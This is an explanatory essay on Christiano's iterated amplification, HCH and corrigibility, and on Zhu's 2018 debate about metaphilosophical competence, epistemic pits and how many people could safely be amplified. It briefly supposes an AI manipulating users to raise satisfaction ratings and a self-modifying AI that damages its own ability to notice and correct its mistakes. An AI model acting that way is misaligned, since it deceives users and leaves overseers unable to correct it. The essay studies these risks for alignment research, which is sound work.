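# Metaphilosophical competence and human safety problems in amplified human reasoning

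## Iterated amplification and the humans inside it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training a powerful AI system from many short pieces of human judgement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI when the main paper appeared, developed it in blog posts from 2016 onwards. A person works on a hard question with help from several copies of an AI. A new AI then learns to produce the answers they reached together, but quickly and on its own. The person then works with copies of the new AI, and the cycle repeats.

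No one writes down a formula for a good answer, so the finished system takes its standards from the people who took part. Between 2016 and 2018, critics on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites for discussing such research, argued that those people might be wrong about philosophy, might drift in their values, or might break down when they saw strange or manipulative material.

### The problem of judging hard tasks

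Machine-learning systems learn from a training signal, which is any way of scoring or correcting what they do. A program can compute the signal for a game of Go, and people can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) concerns tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or understand enough of them to judge how well an AI is doing them. Waiting for results works in principle, but it may take ten years to find out whether a transit system was well designed.

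The usual workaround is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what people want. For example, user satisfaction can stand in for long-term benefit to society. But a system that optimizes hard for satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate users into giving high ones.

### One round, step by step

In the paper's version of amplification, a person, H, receives a question Q and can consult a trainable question-answering model, X. H asks X a fixed number of sub-questions, one at a time, and then uses the replies to write an answer to Q. Amplification assumes that H with several calls to X does better than X alone.

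In the distillation step that follows, the researchers collect many pairs of questions and final answers, and train X to answer the questions without the conversation in between. A forum critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the recursion as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), with a human present in every round.

X starts out answering at random, so at first H can answer only what a person can answer unaided. X learns those answers. H can then handle slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and X learns those answers too. The gain per round can be small. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

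Asking a real person about every training question would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, which learns to predict which sub-question H would pose next and what final answer H would give. H′ then takes H's place while the system generates the data that trains X. The "human inside" is therefore, much of the time, a prediction of a human. The real human has to keep supplying fresh samples, because X keeps changing and its replies to H′ differ from the earlier ones.

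### A worked example

The paper illustrates the idea with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into questions about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh costs now against costs much later. That last question splits again into interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and how much people simply prefer to have good things sooner.

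Suppose, for round numbers, that every question splits into ten and that this happens at four levels. One consultation sits at the top, with ten below it, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

At ten minutes each, that comes to about 1,850 hours, roughly one person's working year cut into very small pieces. The person at the top reads one question and ten answers. Somebody at the bottom gets a question about bond yields, or about whether a benefit to passengers not yet born counts for less than the same benefit today, and need not know that a railway depends on the reply. No person sees the whole. (Some versions of the scheme keep the pieces small on purpose, to protect the people answering.)

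Amplification never runs this tree in full. For each training question in a round, the human does a single consultation, with ten calls to the current model. Let s(n) be the number of human consultations that the model stands in for after n rounds. The first model imitates one person answering alone, so s(0) = 1. Each of the ten calls stands in for s(n) consultations, so s(n+1) = 1 + 10·s(n), which gives 11, 111, 1,111 and 11,111 after the first four rounds.

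This arithmetic assumes perfect copying, but a distilled model is normally a little worse than the team it imitates. Mistakes also compound. If an answer needed all ten of its sub-answers to be right, and each was independently right 99% of the time, the answer would be right about 90% of the time. One level further up, the figure would be about 37%. Real questions can usually tolerate more error than that. Still, Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, treats "reliability amplification" as an important part of the plan. This would combine copies that are each right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. Zhu lists as an open question how to make the system more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour.

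### HCH, the imagined limit

If the tree continues forever, it becomes what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* defines it through an imaginary person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on.

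Nobody could build this, since it needs unlimited copies. It serves as a target by giving a fairly exact meaning to what a given person would conclude with unlimited help from people just like them. Christiano thought it was the best way then available to specify a human's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems. He hoped that buildable approximations would stay in line with that judgement, at least when the human was suitably prudent and wise. Much of the later argument is about that condition.

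There is a technical wrinkle too. A definition that refers to itself can have more than one solution, and a commenter, cousin_it, pointed out under the post that some of the solutions might be weird. (If every copy of Hugh merely passes on whatever the copy below replied, any reply at all satisfies the definition.)

A model trained by amplification does not contain such a tree, because training discards the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to reach its answers in its own way, so HCH is at most a guide to what those answers should be.

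### Overseer, user and intent alignment

Humans have two roles in the scheme. The overseer (H in the account above) is the human whose judgement trains the AI, and the user is the person the finished AI works for. One person can be both, but that would be rare in a commercial product, because a company might pay a few dozen careful people to oversee training and then sell the result to millions. The company can select and train its overseers but has much less control over who its users are or what they ask for.

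The scheme offers the user something narrower than the word "alignment" may suggest. In Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an AI is aligned with a person, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is called intent alignment, and Christiano defined it in nearly the same way on the podcast AXRP (2021). An assistant who buys you apples because they think you like them, when you would have preferred oranges, is mistaken but still aligned in this sense. So is an assistant who makes a moral error on your behalf. Christiano wanted a term that would separate this problem from others, such as "solving philosophy".

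According to Zhu's FAQ, the agenda promises help of the kind a team of 1,000 competent people could give over ten years, at far less cost and in far less time. It does not promise assistants that can prevent nuclear war or make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. Zhu also addresses the complaint that such AIs might serve philosophically incompetent humans, who then miss most of the value the universe could hold. He replies that this may happen, but that it would still be better than an AI that kills everyone, and that it is a separate question. The critics were not convinced that it could be kept separate.

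### Corrigibility and the basin of attraction

An AI that can be mistaken about what people want should let them correct it. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the term in the broadest possible sense. A corrigible AI in this sense helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify their preferences, and keep effective control of their resources and AI systems. Much other writing on the subject uses "corrigibility" for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch.

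Christiano expects corrigibility to come fairly easily in an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Those preferences include not being lied to and having the AI stop when someone presses the off button, and the AI needs only a rough model of people to predict that.

Christiano's bolder claim is that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time. An agent with slightly distorted values will ordinarily build successors that share the distortion or make it worse. But if a corrigible agent has a slightly wrong picture of the overseer's preferences, that picture still includes the overseer's preference for a more accurate one, so the agent prefers successors that get the overseer's preferences more nearly right. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", a mathematical term for the set of starting points from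 which a system settles into the same end state. He compares such AI systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, whereas others picture them on a balance beam.

If he is right, designers need to get an AI's values and philosophical views close enough to humanity's, but not exactly the same. He applies the same reasoning to amplification, arguing that the values of a growing team of copies may drift, but the team will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to break corrigibility.

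Christiano acknowledges that the argument is informal and that learned corrigibility does not protect adequately when the learning itself fails, for instance on inputs unlike those in training. Critics went further and disputed the claim that there is a basin of attraction. Zhu reports that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility proved unlearnable or fragile.

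### Why people found it attractive

Iterated amplification needs no formal theory of human values. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older idea, tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. For tasks too hard for humans, it needs a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would want if they were less limited. Christiano and colleagues object that no amount of observed behaviour can settle which such model is right. In amplification, X learns values as part of H's reasoning. When H weighs a shorter commute against a demolished street, X learns that weighting together with the traffic forecast. A human also endorses the reasoning X learns from, since a human chose the sub-questions and interpreted the answers.

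The approach also had a strategic appeal. Zhu describes the aim as assistants that could compete with AIs built without such care, so that a country in an arms race would not have to choose between a powerful AI and one that stays under control.

The experimental support in 2018 was slight and involved no humans. The paper tested five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, and a hard-coded algorithm stood in for H. X learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model that was shown the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These results are decent evidence that the training loop can work when nobody supplies the right final answers, but, as the paper says, they are not evidence about whether people can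 break up real questions. OpenAI's public announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being at a very early stage and left work with actual humans for later.

### The debate in time

People raised objections while Christiano was still developing the proposal. He posted the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and the corrigibility argument on 10 June 2017. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted on 19 October 2017, describes how his scheme resembles DeepMind's Go program, which improves its quick guesses by imitating the results of its own slower search. By then Wei Dai, whose objections recur throughout this dispute, was a regular critic in the comments on Christiano's blog.

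Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* on 16 March 2018. His overall objection was that he could see no concrete, consistent version of the whole scheme that worked. Christiano's definition of alignment appeared on 7 April, before Yudkowsky's critique was posted on LessWrong. LessWrong's index page for *Iterated Amplification* dates that posting to 19 May and Zhu's FAQ to 1 July.

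The paper followed in October 2018. On 29 October, Christiano began reissuing his older posts on the AI Alignment Forum as the sequence *Iterated Amplification* (2018). Many of the posts therefore have two dates, and a comment from late 2018 may be about a post written in early 2016.

According to a reply in the LessWrong thread *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, the proposal was still plausible by 2021 but limited in how capable its models could become and how large a tree of questions they could use. These limits led to a successor method, imitative generalisation, which rests on very similar assumptions. In March 2026, a long-standing sceptic rejected the whole line of research as a dead end in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, but hoped to rescue the idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve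 of.

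## Metaphilosophical competence and epistemic pits

Three months before publishing the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, Alex Zhu (zhukeepa) made an argument that is hard to reconcile with it. LessWrong's index page *Meta-Philosophy* dates his post, *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*, to 1 April 2018. Zhu begins by imagining a button that lets whoever presses it name a person, who then becomes 10^15 (a million billion) times more powerful. He does not specify the exact mix of faster thought, greater intelligence and more resources, but it is enough for that person to overpower the rest of the world easily.

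Some people look like terrible choices. An angsty teenager might kill everyone, and so might a naive negative utilitarian, who thinks only reducing suffering matters morally. Other people might be fine. Zhu notes that even the terrible choices have human genomes, grew up in human societies and, he thinks, almost certainly care about humanity's future. If they are still dangerous, giving an AI human values won't be enough to make it safe.

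The button is much cruder than iterated amplification, but the number is not absurd. With ten sub-questions per question, fifteen perfect rounds would produce a model that stands in for about 1.1 × 10^15 human consultations, and a bad habit of thought in the original person could be present in all of them.

Christiano seems not to have minded work on this side of the question. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran an alignment prize with his money, awarded Zhu $1,000 for a group of LessWrong posts and praised the discussion the posts had started.

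### The argument in steps

Zhu's post is informal, but the reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Intelligence does not guarantee good reasoning about what is true or what matters.
2. Someone with decisive power over the world has much less reason to listen to people who disagree.
3. Some acts cannot be undone.
4. So a person with ordinary human values and enough power could reach a badly wrong conclusion, hold on to it, and act on it in a way that nobody can reverse.

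The second step is there to deal with an obvious reply from history. Humanity has not clearly got stuck for good in any error so far, which might suggest that people find their way out eventually. Zhu thinks the reason is that no single ideology has ever dominated the world, so there was always somebody outside it to argue with. The button takes away the need to listen to that somebody. (Whether power really does this to people is an empirical question.)

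His examples of irreversible acts are genocide, rearranging society so that it can never escape its error, and building a superintelligence without appreciating the risks. He considers the last, which a person could do with the best of intentions, both the most disastrous and the least obviously disastrous.

The four steps also rely on an unstated premise that amplification does not itself supply the missing judgement. A mind that powerful might quickly notice its own bad habits. One commenter made a similar point, suggesting that amplification probably won't cure a selfish or sociopathic person but may well cure poor decision-making. Someone replied that decision-making would improve greatly but mostly still fall short, and gave the example of a man who is selfish because he believes everyone else is. Others respond to him in kind, which confirms his belief. If he understood this loop, he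 could try being generous and see what happened, but greater intelligence does not ensure that he looks for it, especially if he thinks his values are fixed.

That seems right for a modest gain in ability. It is much harder to assess for a gain of 10^15, and people's guesses about who would be safe to amplify differ enormously.

### Epistemic pits, and how anyone would know

Zhu's main fear about amplifying anyone's reasoning is the epistemic pit, a critically wrong conclusion that a reasoner takes a huge or infinite amount of time to abandon. The person's way of handling evidence keeps them from correcting the mistake. Even a big mistake isn't a pit if evidence will correct it in a few years.

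Zhu's own example was religion. He thought that if a religious leader became massively more powerful, the whole world would more likely than not stay religious forever. The reasoning, given in another comment, was that religious people rely on logical consistency in everyday life, so if they reflected fully they would want true beliefs and become atheists, but they can't be trusted to get there by reflecting. A believer would dispute that full reflection leads to atheism.

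Somebody in the 2018 thread suggested that Buddhist enlightenment carries real knowledge, which would put almost everyone who has ever lived in an epistemic pit for lacking it. Zhu himself later took up religion as a subject. *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion* came out of four two-hour conversations about his perspective, and the podcast *Debating the Perennial Philosophy* introduces him as working on a framework to connect AI alignment with mysticism. Readers who liked the 2018 example may think he is moving towards an epistemic pit, while readers who share his later interests may think he is getting out of one. The definition of an epistemic pit doesn't settle which of them is right.

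A commenter had raised this objection in general terms. People take forever to abandon an epistemic pit, but they also never abandon a correct conclusion, so the commenter asked how anyone inside a pit could tell the difference. Outside help may not work either. If you travelled back in time to argue against an old error and brought proof that future society agreed with you, your listeners would take the proof as a sign of how far humanity was going to degenerate. The commenter therefore asked what use the concept was.

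The reply, with a grin, was that it would be great to have sound metaphilosophical principles for telling pits from correct conclusions. This more or less concedes the point and treats it as a research problem. Another comment described a hypothetical society that has been through several rounds of Newspeak, the language in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that leaves people no words for dissent. This makes the problem look worse, because people there would also lack the words they need to suspect that language limits thought.

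The objection shows that you cannot tell whether one of your beliefs is a pit just by examining how it feels to hold it. But the concept can still be useful, because people can judge a way of forming beliefs without first knowing which beliefs are true. For example, a government that jails its critics will be slow to discover its errors, whatever they are. So the concept works better when applied to procedures, by asking whether a person or an AI looks for objections and can reverse its actions.

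### Was slavery a mistake of fact?

The same commenter gave slavery as an example of a pit that humanity had fallen into and then left, after a very long time and several armed conflicts. Another participant said that slavery cannot be an epistemic pit because the error was moral. In this view, people who accepted slavery had different values from ours, which is not the same as being wrong about the world. A third disagreed, arguing that someone who learns to register the fear in a slave's eyes has learned something and will probably treat slaves differently.

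A fourth commenter thought the two of them were using different definitions. Under one, a pit is epistemic if new information would free a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power; under the other, it is epistemic if new information would free an actual human. Facts and values are cleanly separated in the perfect reasoner, but not in people or, the commenter expected, in any AI that people will build. The person who had brought up slavery then withdrew that example and proposed creationism as a better one.

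They may have given up too early, since the answer depends on what moral claims are. An essay in the journal The Philosopher describes a position it calls dogmatic realism, on which some practices are objectively forbidden and people can have false beliefs about which ones. On this view, ancient slaveholders were breaking a moral law, and those who thought slavery permissible were wrong in much the way someone can be wrong about the age of the Earth. If moral claims only express what people care about, slavery was not a pit, however terrible it was. The essay also predicts that later generations will be appalled at present-day prisons, call centres and atomic weapons, so some current practices may be moral pits too.

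A further question is how people get out of epistemic pits. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Be An Asch-Hole* (2014) imagines bringing a white Southerner from the early 1800s to the present, to live for a few years among people who nearly all think slavery is wrong. The post leaves open whether the visitor would learn many new facts. If the visitor came to agree anyway, the cause might be social pressure from the neighbours. (The title alludes to Solomon Asch, whose experiments showed people giving plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room did.) That would be a problem for Zhu's button, because someone with absolute power has little reason to care about other people's disapproval.

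A ruler who preserves slavery forever is a catastrophe whether the fault lies in the ruler's factual beliefs or values, so the dispute hardly affects the danger. It matters a good deal for the remedy, though, because better reasoning can correct a false belief but may not change someone who understands the facts and does not care.

### Bad judgement or bad values?

The angsty teenager is a sharper example of the same difficulty. A teenager who wants to kill everyone might misunderstand their own values, or those might simply be their values. A commenter tried several ways of finding out which. The easy case is a wish that depends on a factual mistake. If the teenager wants to kill everyone only because they believe the moon is made of green cheese, anyone can point out the mistake, but most cases don't involve such a clear error.

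Talking the teenager out of it would mostly be evidence of the persuader's skill, since a good enough persuader can talk some people into anything. Later regret is not a reliable test either, because someone who rewired their own brain to want only paperclips would never regret it. The commenter concluded that nobody understands philosophical mistakes well enough to say when a person is making one.

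The same commenter doubted that nearly everyone cares about humanity's future in any useful sense. A tenth-century monk might hope that Judgement Day comes soon, and a warlord might hope that his tribe conquers the others. Both wishes involve human beings, but it's a stretch to call them the same value.

This is a problem for Zhu's choice of examples, though probably not for his conclusion. To show that human values are not enough, he needs examples of people with decent values and poor judgement. If the teenager is just malicious, the thought experiment shows only that malicious people should not have power. The religious leader and the well-meaning person who builds a superintelligence too early are better examples, because either could wish everyone well and still do permanent harm.

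### Why the argument covers any agent that builds a stronger one

Zhu thinks non-human agents could face the same problem. His example is Clippy, an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and plans to build a far more powerful successor. Clippy doesn't care about human morality, but it doesn't want the successor to get stuck in a false belief or do something irreversible that leads to fewer paperclips. So Clippy needs a successor with good judgement, for the same reason people do.

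Clippy may not realise this in time. Zhu expects that it probably would eventually, but perhaps only after doing irreversible damage, such as creating a "daemon", a subsystem that pursues its own goals. Clippy might also already be in a pit where it would never see the issue.

People argued about this at length in the comments on Zhu's *Another take on agent foundations* (2018), a follow-up from July. It discusses what he calls zero-shot reasoning, which is roughly getting a complicated plan right the first time, without trial runs. A sceptic expected that a self-improving AI would understand that a change might damage its ability to fix mistakes, and would try the change on a copy first. Most bugs only make a system somewhat worse. OpenAI's game-playing bots, for instance, once had a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25, and the sceptic expected such errors to slow learning without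 causing a catastrophe. The sceptic complained that the other side was imagining an AI "way dumber than humans".

On the other side, a commenter thought that reasoning correctly about self-modification might require a complicated theory, and that an AI could become able to modify itself before it noticed it needed one. The AI might count on its future self to regret a bad change and reverse it, without seeing that the change would also keep it from feeling that regret. Eurisko, an early self-modifying program, is a loose historical example, since it sometimes broke itself so badly that its programmer had to restart it.

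Small risks also add up. If each revision had an independent one-in-a-million chance of introducing a critical error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 63% after a million revisions and more than 99.99% after ten million. The sceptic answered that a competent system would keep correcting its course, so the errors would not simply accumulate.

That answer is convincing for errors that show up as worse performance. It is less convincing for errors, such as epistemic pits, that change the standard by which the AI judges its own performance, because the AI would then approve of the result.

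### Becoming competent first

A natural response is that nobody needs to be fully competent when the button is pressed. They only need enough sense to work out what good reasoning is before doing anything else. Once they had a formal specification of good reasoning, they could build a successor guaranteed to meet it, and act after that. Zhu calls this starting level "proto-metaphilosophical" competence and says he would feel good about it if he could be confident things would go that way.

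Zhu isn't confident, because thinking takes time and events may force decisions before it is finished. If the work took a few seconds, this wouldn't be a problem. If it takes much longer, he imagines the thinker dealing with a nuclear threat, then with synthetic viruses, then deciding that powerful AI is the only solution, and then making the AI stronger because it isn't strong enough yet. No single decision is stupid, but by the end something irreversible has happened and the philosophy is still unfinished.

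This worry applies rather poorly to the button, because someone who can easily overpower the rest of the world should be able to stop a nuclear war and then take time to think. It applies better where several powerful parties compete, or where an AI has only a small lead over its rivals. Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) reports the private views of some people, one of whom expected the first human-level AI to gain a big lead, quickly make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and then leave the philosophical questions to those copies. Without that lead, the copies may have no quiet period in which to think.

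### What the term means

Zhu first used the term "rationality", but people told him the word already had too many meanings. He apologised for the clumsiness of its replacement, "metaphilosophical competence". He describes a competent person as someone who makes it a priority to reach true beliefs and does so fairly quickly. Such a person also appreciates how hard it is to avoid catastrophe in an uncertain world, and works to find out how to do good rather than fooling themselves into thinking they already do.

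Wei Dai objected to this use of the word. Dai uses "metaphilosophy" to mean the study of what philosophical reasoning is, including how humans do it and how one might automate it, so metaphilosophical competence would mean being good at that study. Zhu had described a mixture of rationality and being good at philosophy, and he agreed that he had conflated them.

The argument is easier to follow with the terms apart:

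| Quality | What it is | How someone could have it and still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Skill at solving problems and predicting results | A brilliant engineer never questions the ideology they grew up with |
| Good values | Caring about the right things | A kind ruler imposes a false religion for everyone's benefit |
| Philosophical competence | Reasoning well about philosophical questions, including ethics | A good moral philosopher cannot explain their method well enough to build it into an AI |
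| Metaphilosophical competence, in Dai's sense | Understanding how philosophical reasoning works and how to teach or automate it | A researcher finds a correct method but cannot carry it out fast enough to use it |

Zhu still suspected that anyone with enough rationality, philosophical competence or metaphilosophical competence would have enough of all three. He thinks of philosophy as a science with very few, very noisy data, namely people's intuitions. A theory such as utilitarianism is a hypothesis that fits many of these intuitions and misses others. On this view, a sufficiently rational AI would find philosophy no stranger than the rest of science, and philosophers disagree mainly because most people are confused.

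Dai found this plausible but not convincing. A person could work out what rationality requires and have no motive to act on it, like a robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a speaker. People also start from different intuitions. Good intuitions seem to be part of being good at philosophy, and it isn't obvious that rationality provides them. Dai blamed the disagreements on the lack of foundations that everyone accepts, which lets a critic challenge any theory by challenging its assumptions.

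Dai's argument seems stronger, at least on whether we can assume that competence in science brings competence in philosophy. This matters because an AI that becomes excellent at science should also become good at philosophy if Zhu is right, but could still go badly wrong about ethics if Dai is right.

Christiano hopes that a corrigible AI will let people correct it. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (December 2025) points out a further complication, which is that an AI with better philosophical judgement than its overseers would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters.

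### Agent foundations as a formal account of competence

If hardly anyone has the competence Zhu describes, copying human judgement will not provide it, and somebody has to work out what it consists of. Zhu thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was doing this in its research on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. He published this interpretation in *My take on agent foundations*, on the same day as the button example, and stressed that he had not discussed it with MIRI.

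Zhu saw the goal as writing exact specifications of properties such as "does not fall into epistemic pits". Researchers could then use these to check a system of any design, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. One use would be to guarantee that AIs stay aligned through distillation in ALBA, an earlier version of Christiano's scheme. Zhu wrote that many people instead assume the goal is to build an AI out of parts, with separate modules for decision theory, uncertainty and so on, an approach he expected to fail.

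His main example was logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. The theory treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, and the price is the reasoner's confidence in it. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

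Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing claims of a certain kind at 30 cents, and every one of them turns out to be true. A trader who spots the pattern buys one share, waits for it to pay, and buys the next. The trader gains 70 cents each time and never has more than 30 cents at risk. After n claims:

profit = 0.70 × n dollars

This grows without limit, so a reasoner who never learned from the pattern would fail the criterion. Zhu's idea is that a permanent epistemic pit is always a pattern that a trader could exploit forever. He concluded that meeting the criterion is necessary and sufficient for not being stuck in a pit in the limit. MIRI's algorithm for meeting it is far too slow to use, but Zhu cared about the algorithm mainly as proof that the criterion can be met.

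The idea is elegant, but it covers much less than the pits that worried him. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, so a reasoner could believe nonsense for a trillion years, then reform, and still pass, because a finite stretch of bad prices gives a trader only a finite profit. Zhu's definition of a pit includes those that last a huge but finite time, and a trillion years of error would be enough for a catastrophe. The market also needs claims that eventually pay out. A proof can settle a question in arithmetic, but no agreed procedure ever pays the holders of shares in "slavery is wrong", so a reasoner could misprice that claim forever without giving any trader a sure profit.

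Dai wrote that solving every problem on MIRI's agenda would lead to better general reasoning, but that MIRI still could not build an AI that was competent at philosophy.

A commenter who defended MIRI's work agreed with Zhu that making fuzzy notions precise was a key motivation, but said that formal verification was not. The commenter compared AI researchers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had invented calculus or orbital mechanics. In the commenter's view, those subjects help because they let engineers know what they are doing, and being able to machine-check the parts is a much smaller benefit. The commenter also quoted Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, on how small early choices can do lasting damage. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character rather than store its length, and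 that choice was still causing security holes decades later.

Work on agent foundations continues, for example at Dovetail, a research group that wants to understand mathematically what AI agents are. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* welcomes the group's mission but notes that people in the area still haven't settled what agent foundations is.

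## How many people could safely be made vastly more powerful

Zhu ended his post about the button by asking readers how many living people had enough metaphilosophical competence to be amplified safely, and how hard they thought AI alignment was. He suspected that the number of people was a crux, meaning that changing their minds about it would change people's conclusions. Someone who thinks huge numbers of people could be amplified safely will tend to trust machine-learning methods built on human judgement and be fairly relaxed about the future, while someone who thinks practically nobody could be will want theory first.

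Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 people would each have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe if made vastly more powerful. He held this guess weakly and said he wouldn't be surprised if his estimate ended up below ten, or at zero. His main critic in the comment thread thought that more than 1% of all people had to be safe choices.

About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so 1% is 76 million, and the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 760,000. The critic summarised Zhu as believing that 99.99999% of people would mess up most of the time. This slightly overstated the number of safe people in Zhu's view, as it would leave 760.

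Other guesses covered nearly the whole range. One commenter said that no human brain would be safe at that scale, because brains lack "robustness to relative scale". Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, used this term for whether a system stays safe when some of its parts grow stronger than others (for example, a person's ability to plan might grow faster than their patience). Another commenter also answered zero, because anyone so far above everyone else would go mad from solitude. The same commenter thought that if psychological stability were guaranteed, perhaps 90% of adults would do well at achieving their goals.

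When people who know roughly the same facts differ this much, they may be answering different questions, and to some extent they were.

### Compared with what?

The critic first asked whether giving the 100th person on Zhu's list a lot of power would be much worse than the status quo, and if so, why. If nobody presses the button, the world still faces its existing risks, including nuclear war, so the amplified person should be compared with that world rather than with a ruler who never makes a serious mistake.

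Zhu replied that amplifying the 100th person would probably be better than the status quo, which he was also pessimistic about. He saw only one advantage in waiting, which was that humanity would learn more metaphilosophy and whoever was amplified later would start from a better position. He would also feel good about amplifying someone if the world were otherwise clearly about to destroy itself.

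The 100th person only just passes Zhu's test, which is an even chance of avoiding catastrophe. Conceding that this person would be an improvement therefore implies that Zhu gives the ordinary course of events less than an even chance. If that chance were 40%, somebody with a 45% chance would improve the world's prospects and still fail the test. In principle, 76 million people could each leave the world no worse off than it is now even if hardly any of them met Zhu's standard, so both estimates could be right.

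When the critic asked about the 1,000th person, Zhu predicted that the world would end up in a catastrophic epistemic pit. He therefore seems to think that the outcome goes from better than the status quo to disastrous somewhere between the 100th person and the 1,000th, out of billions. His argument doesn't explain why the drop would be so steep, and this is probably the weakest part of his case.

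The two also seem to have had different catastrophes in mind. The critic gave avoiding nuclear war as an example of something an amplified person could do safely and easily. Zhu was also thinking of subtler failures. He expected most amplified people to miss small but important improvements in how they make decisions, which he thought would lead to "catastrophic amounts of waste". A ruler who kept the peace for a million years but never worked out what was worth doing would meet the critic's standard but not Zhu's.

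### Three explanations of ordinary progress

The critic's main argument was a dilemma. If the world does not currently tend to reach good answers, there seems to be little reason to wait for humanity to make metaphilosophical progress before amplifying somebody. If it does, an amplified person could leave in place whatever produces those answers. This would take a decent respect for the way things already work, which is far more common than philosophical brilliance.

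Zhu hadn't said what the something was, so the critic suggested three possibilities:

- Perhaps few people can make philosophical progress, but many can recognise it and adopt it. The world does all right because it contains a large variety of people having ideas. In that case, an amplified person could create lots more people to have ideas.
- Perhaps people can't recognise better views, but those views win anyway, either because they spread more easily or because the people who hold them are more successful. In that case, an amplified person could let people who disagree compete, and then accept the winners' views.
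- Perhaps philosophy advances "one funeral at a time", as people sometimes say of science. Hardly anyone escapes their own bad ideas, but their children start with less baggage. In that case, an amplified person could give the next generation a safe and supportive start and then hand over power.

For each possibility, the critic thought that more than 10% of people would hold that view of progress and use their power accordingly, and that more than 1% would let the world go on deliberating as it does today. The critic usually worried that people would change their minds too far and too fast, and end up with whatever beliefs spread best, true or not. But an amplified person should leave the world better protected against that, unless they made an avoidable mistake. The critic accepted that many people would be hasty and careless with such power, but did not see why practically everyone would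 be.

This is a convincing argument against a figure below 100, because it needs only a small fraction of humanity to have a fairly ordinary kind of restraint. It is much weaker support for 1% or 10%, which are guesses, like Zhu's number.

The proposals also share the problem that someone this powerful could abandon them. Any competition between ideas lasts only as long as the amplified person tolerates its results, which may include views they find disgusting. Handing power to the next generation means giving it to people who may undo everything the giver cared about. Many people would agree to this beforehand, but far fewer might still be keeping to it after a thousand years, and the critic's percentages don't distinguish between these two groups.

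It is also hard to know which explanation is right. The critic told Zhu that confidence in the status quo is itself a strong metaphilosophical claim, and an odd one to make while distrusting everyone else's metaphilosophical conclusions. An amplified person faces the same difficulty if they decide to preserve competition when variety was what mattered. Someone who leaves nearly everything alone avoids it, because they preserve whatever was working without needing to know what it was. The critic's 1% is therefore easier to defend than the 10%.

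### Track records and the trouble with choosing

One reply in the thread was that ordinary philosophical progress has a record of working, though slowly and with reversals, whereas nobody has tried progress by an amplified person. This is a good reason for caution, but its strength depends on whether the record still applies, because humanity built up most of it before it had weapons that could end that progress. In another discussion, a commenter responded to Zhu's worry that emergencies would interrupt a powerful mind before it had finished its philosophy, asking why similar emergencies wouldn't interrupt everyone else now.

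The critic also asked why present-day researchers should be able to solve agent foundations if a superintelligent person could not, and how Zhu could foresee so many difficulties that this person would predictably miss. Zhu agreed that progress by researchers is no better than progress by the amplified person, provided that person makes enough of it, but he wouldn't trust someone to make enough without a strong base to begin with. His answer leaves open how strong the base has to be and why we should think today's researchers have it.

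Another participant thought the main difficulty would be identifying who had a good enough starting point. That requires assessing people's metaphilosophical competence, which itself takes a fair amount of that competence.

The gap between the two estimates makes an enormous difference here. Imagine a test that passes every safe person and wrongly passes only one unsafe person in 1,000:

| | 76 million safe people | 100 safe people |
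|---|---|---|
| Safe people who pass | 76 million | 100 |
| Unsafe people who pass | about 7.5 million | about 7.6 million |
| Chance that a randomly chosen passer is safe | about 91% | about 1 in 76,000 |

If the critic is right, an imperfect test would usually choose well, though a 9% risk of choosing badly is still alarming when the choice is permanent. If Zhu is right, even a test that sounds excellent is useless, and finding the right people would take something like a real theory of good reasoning.

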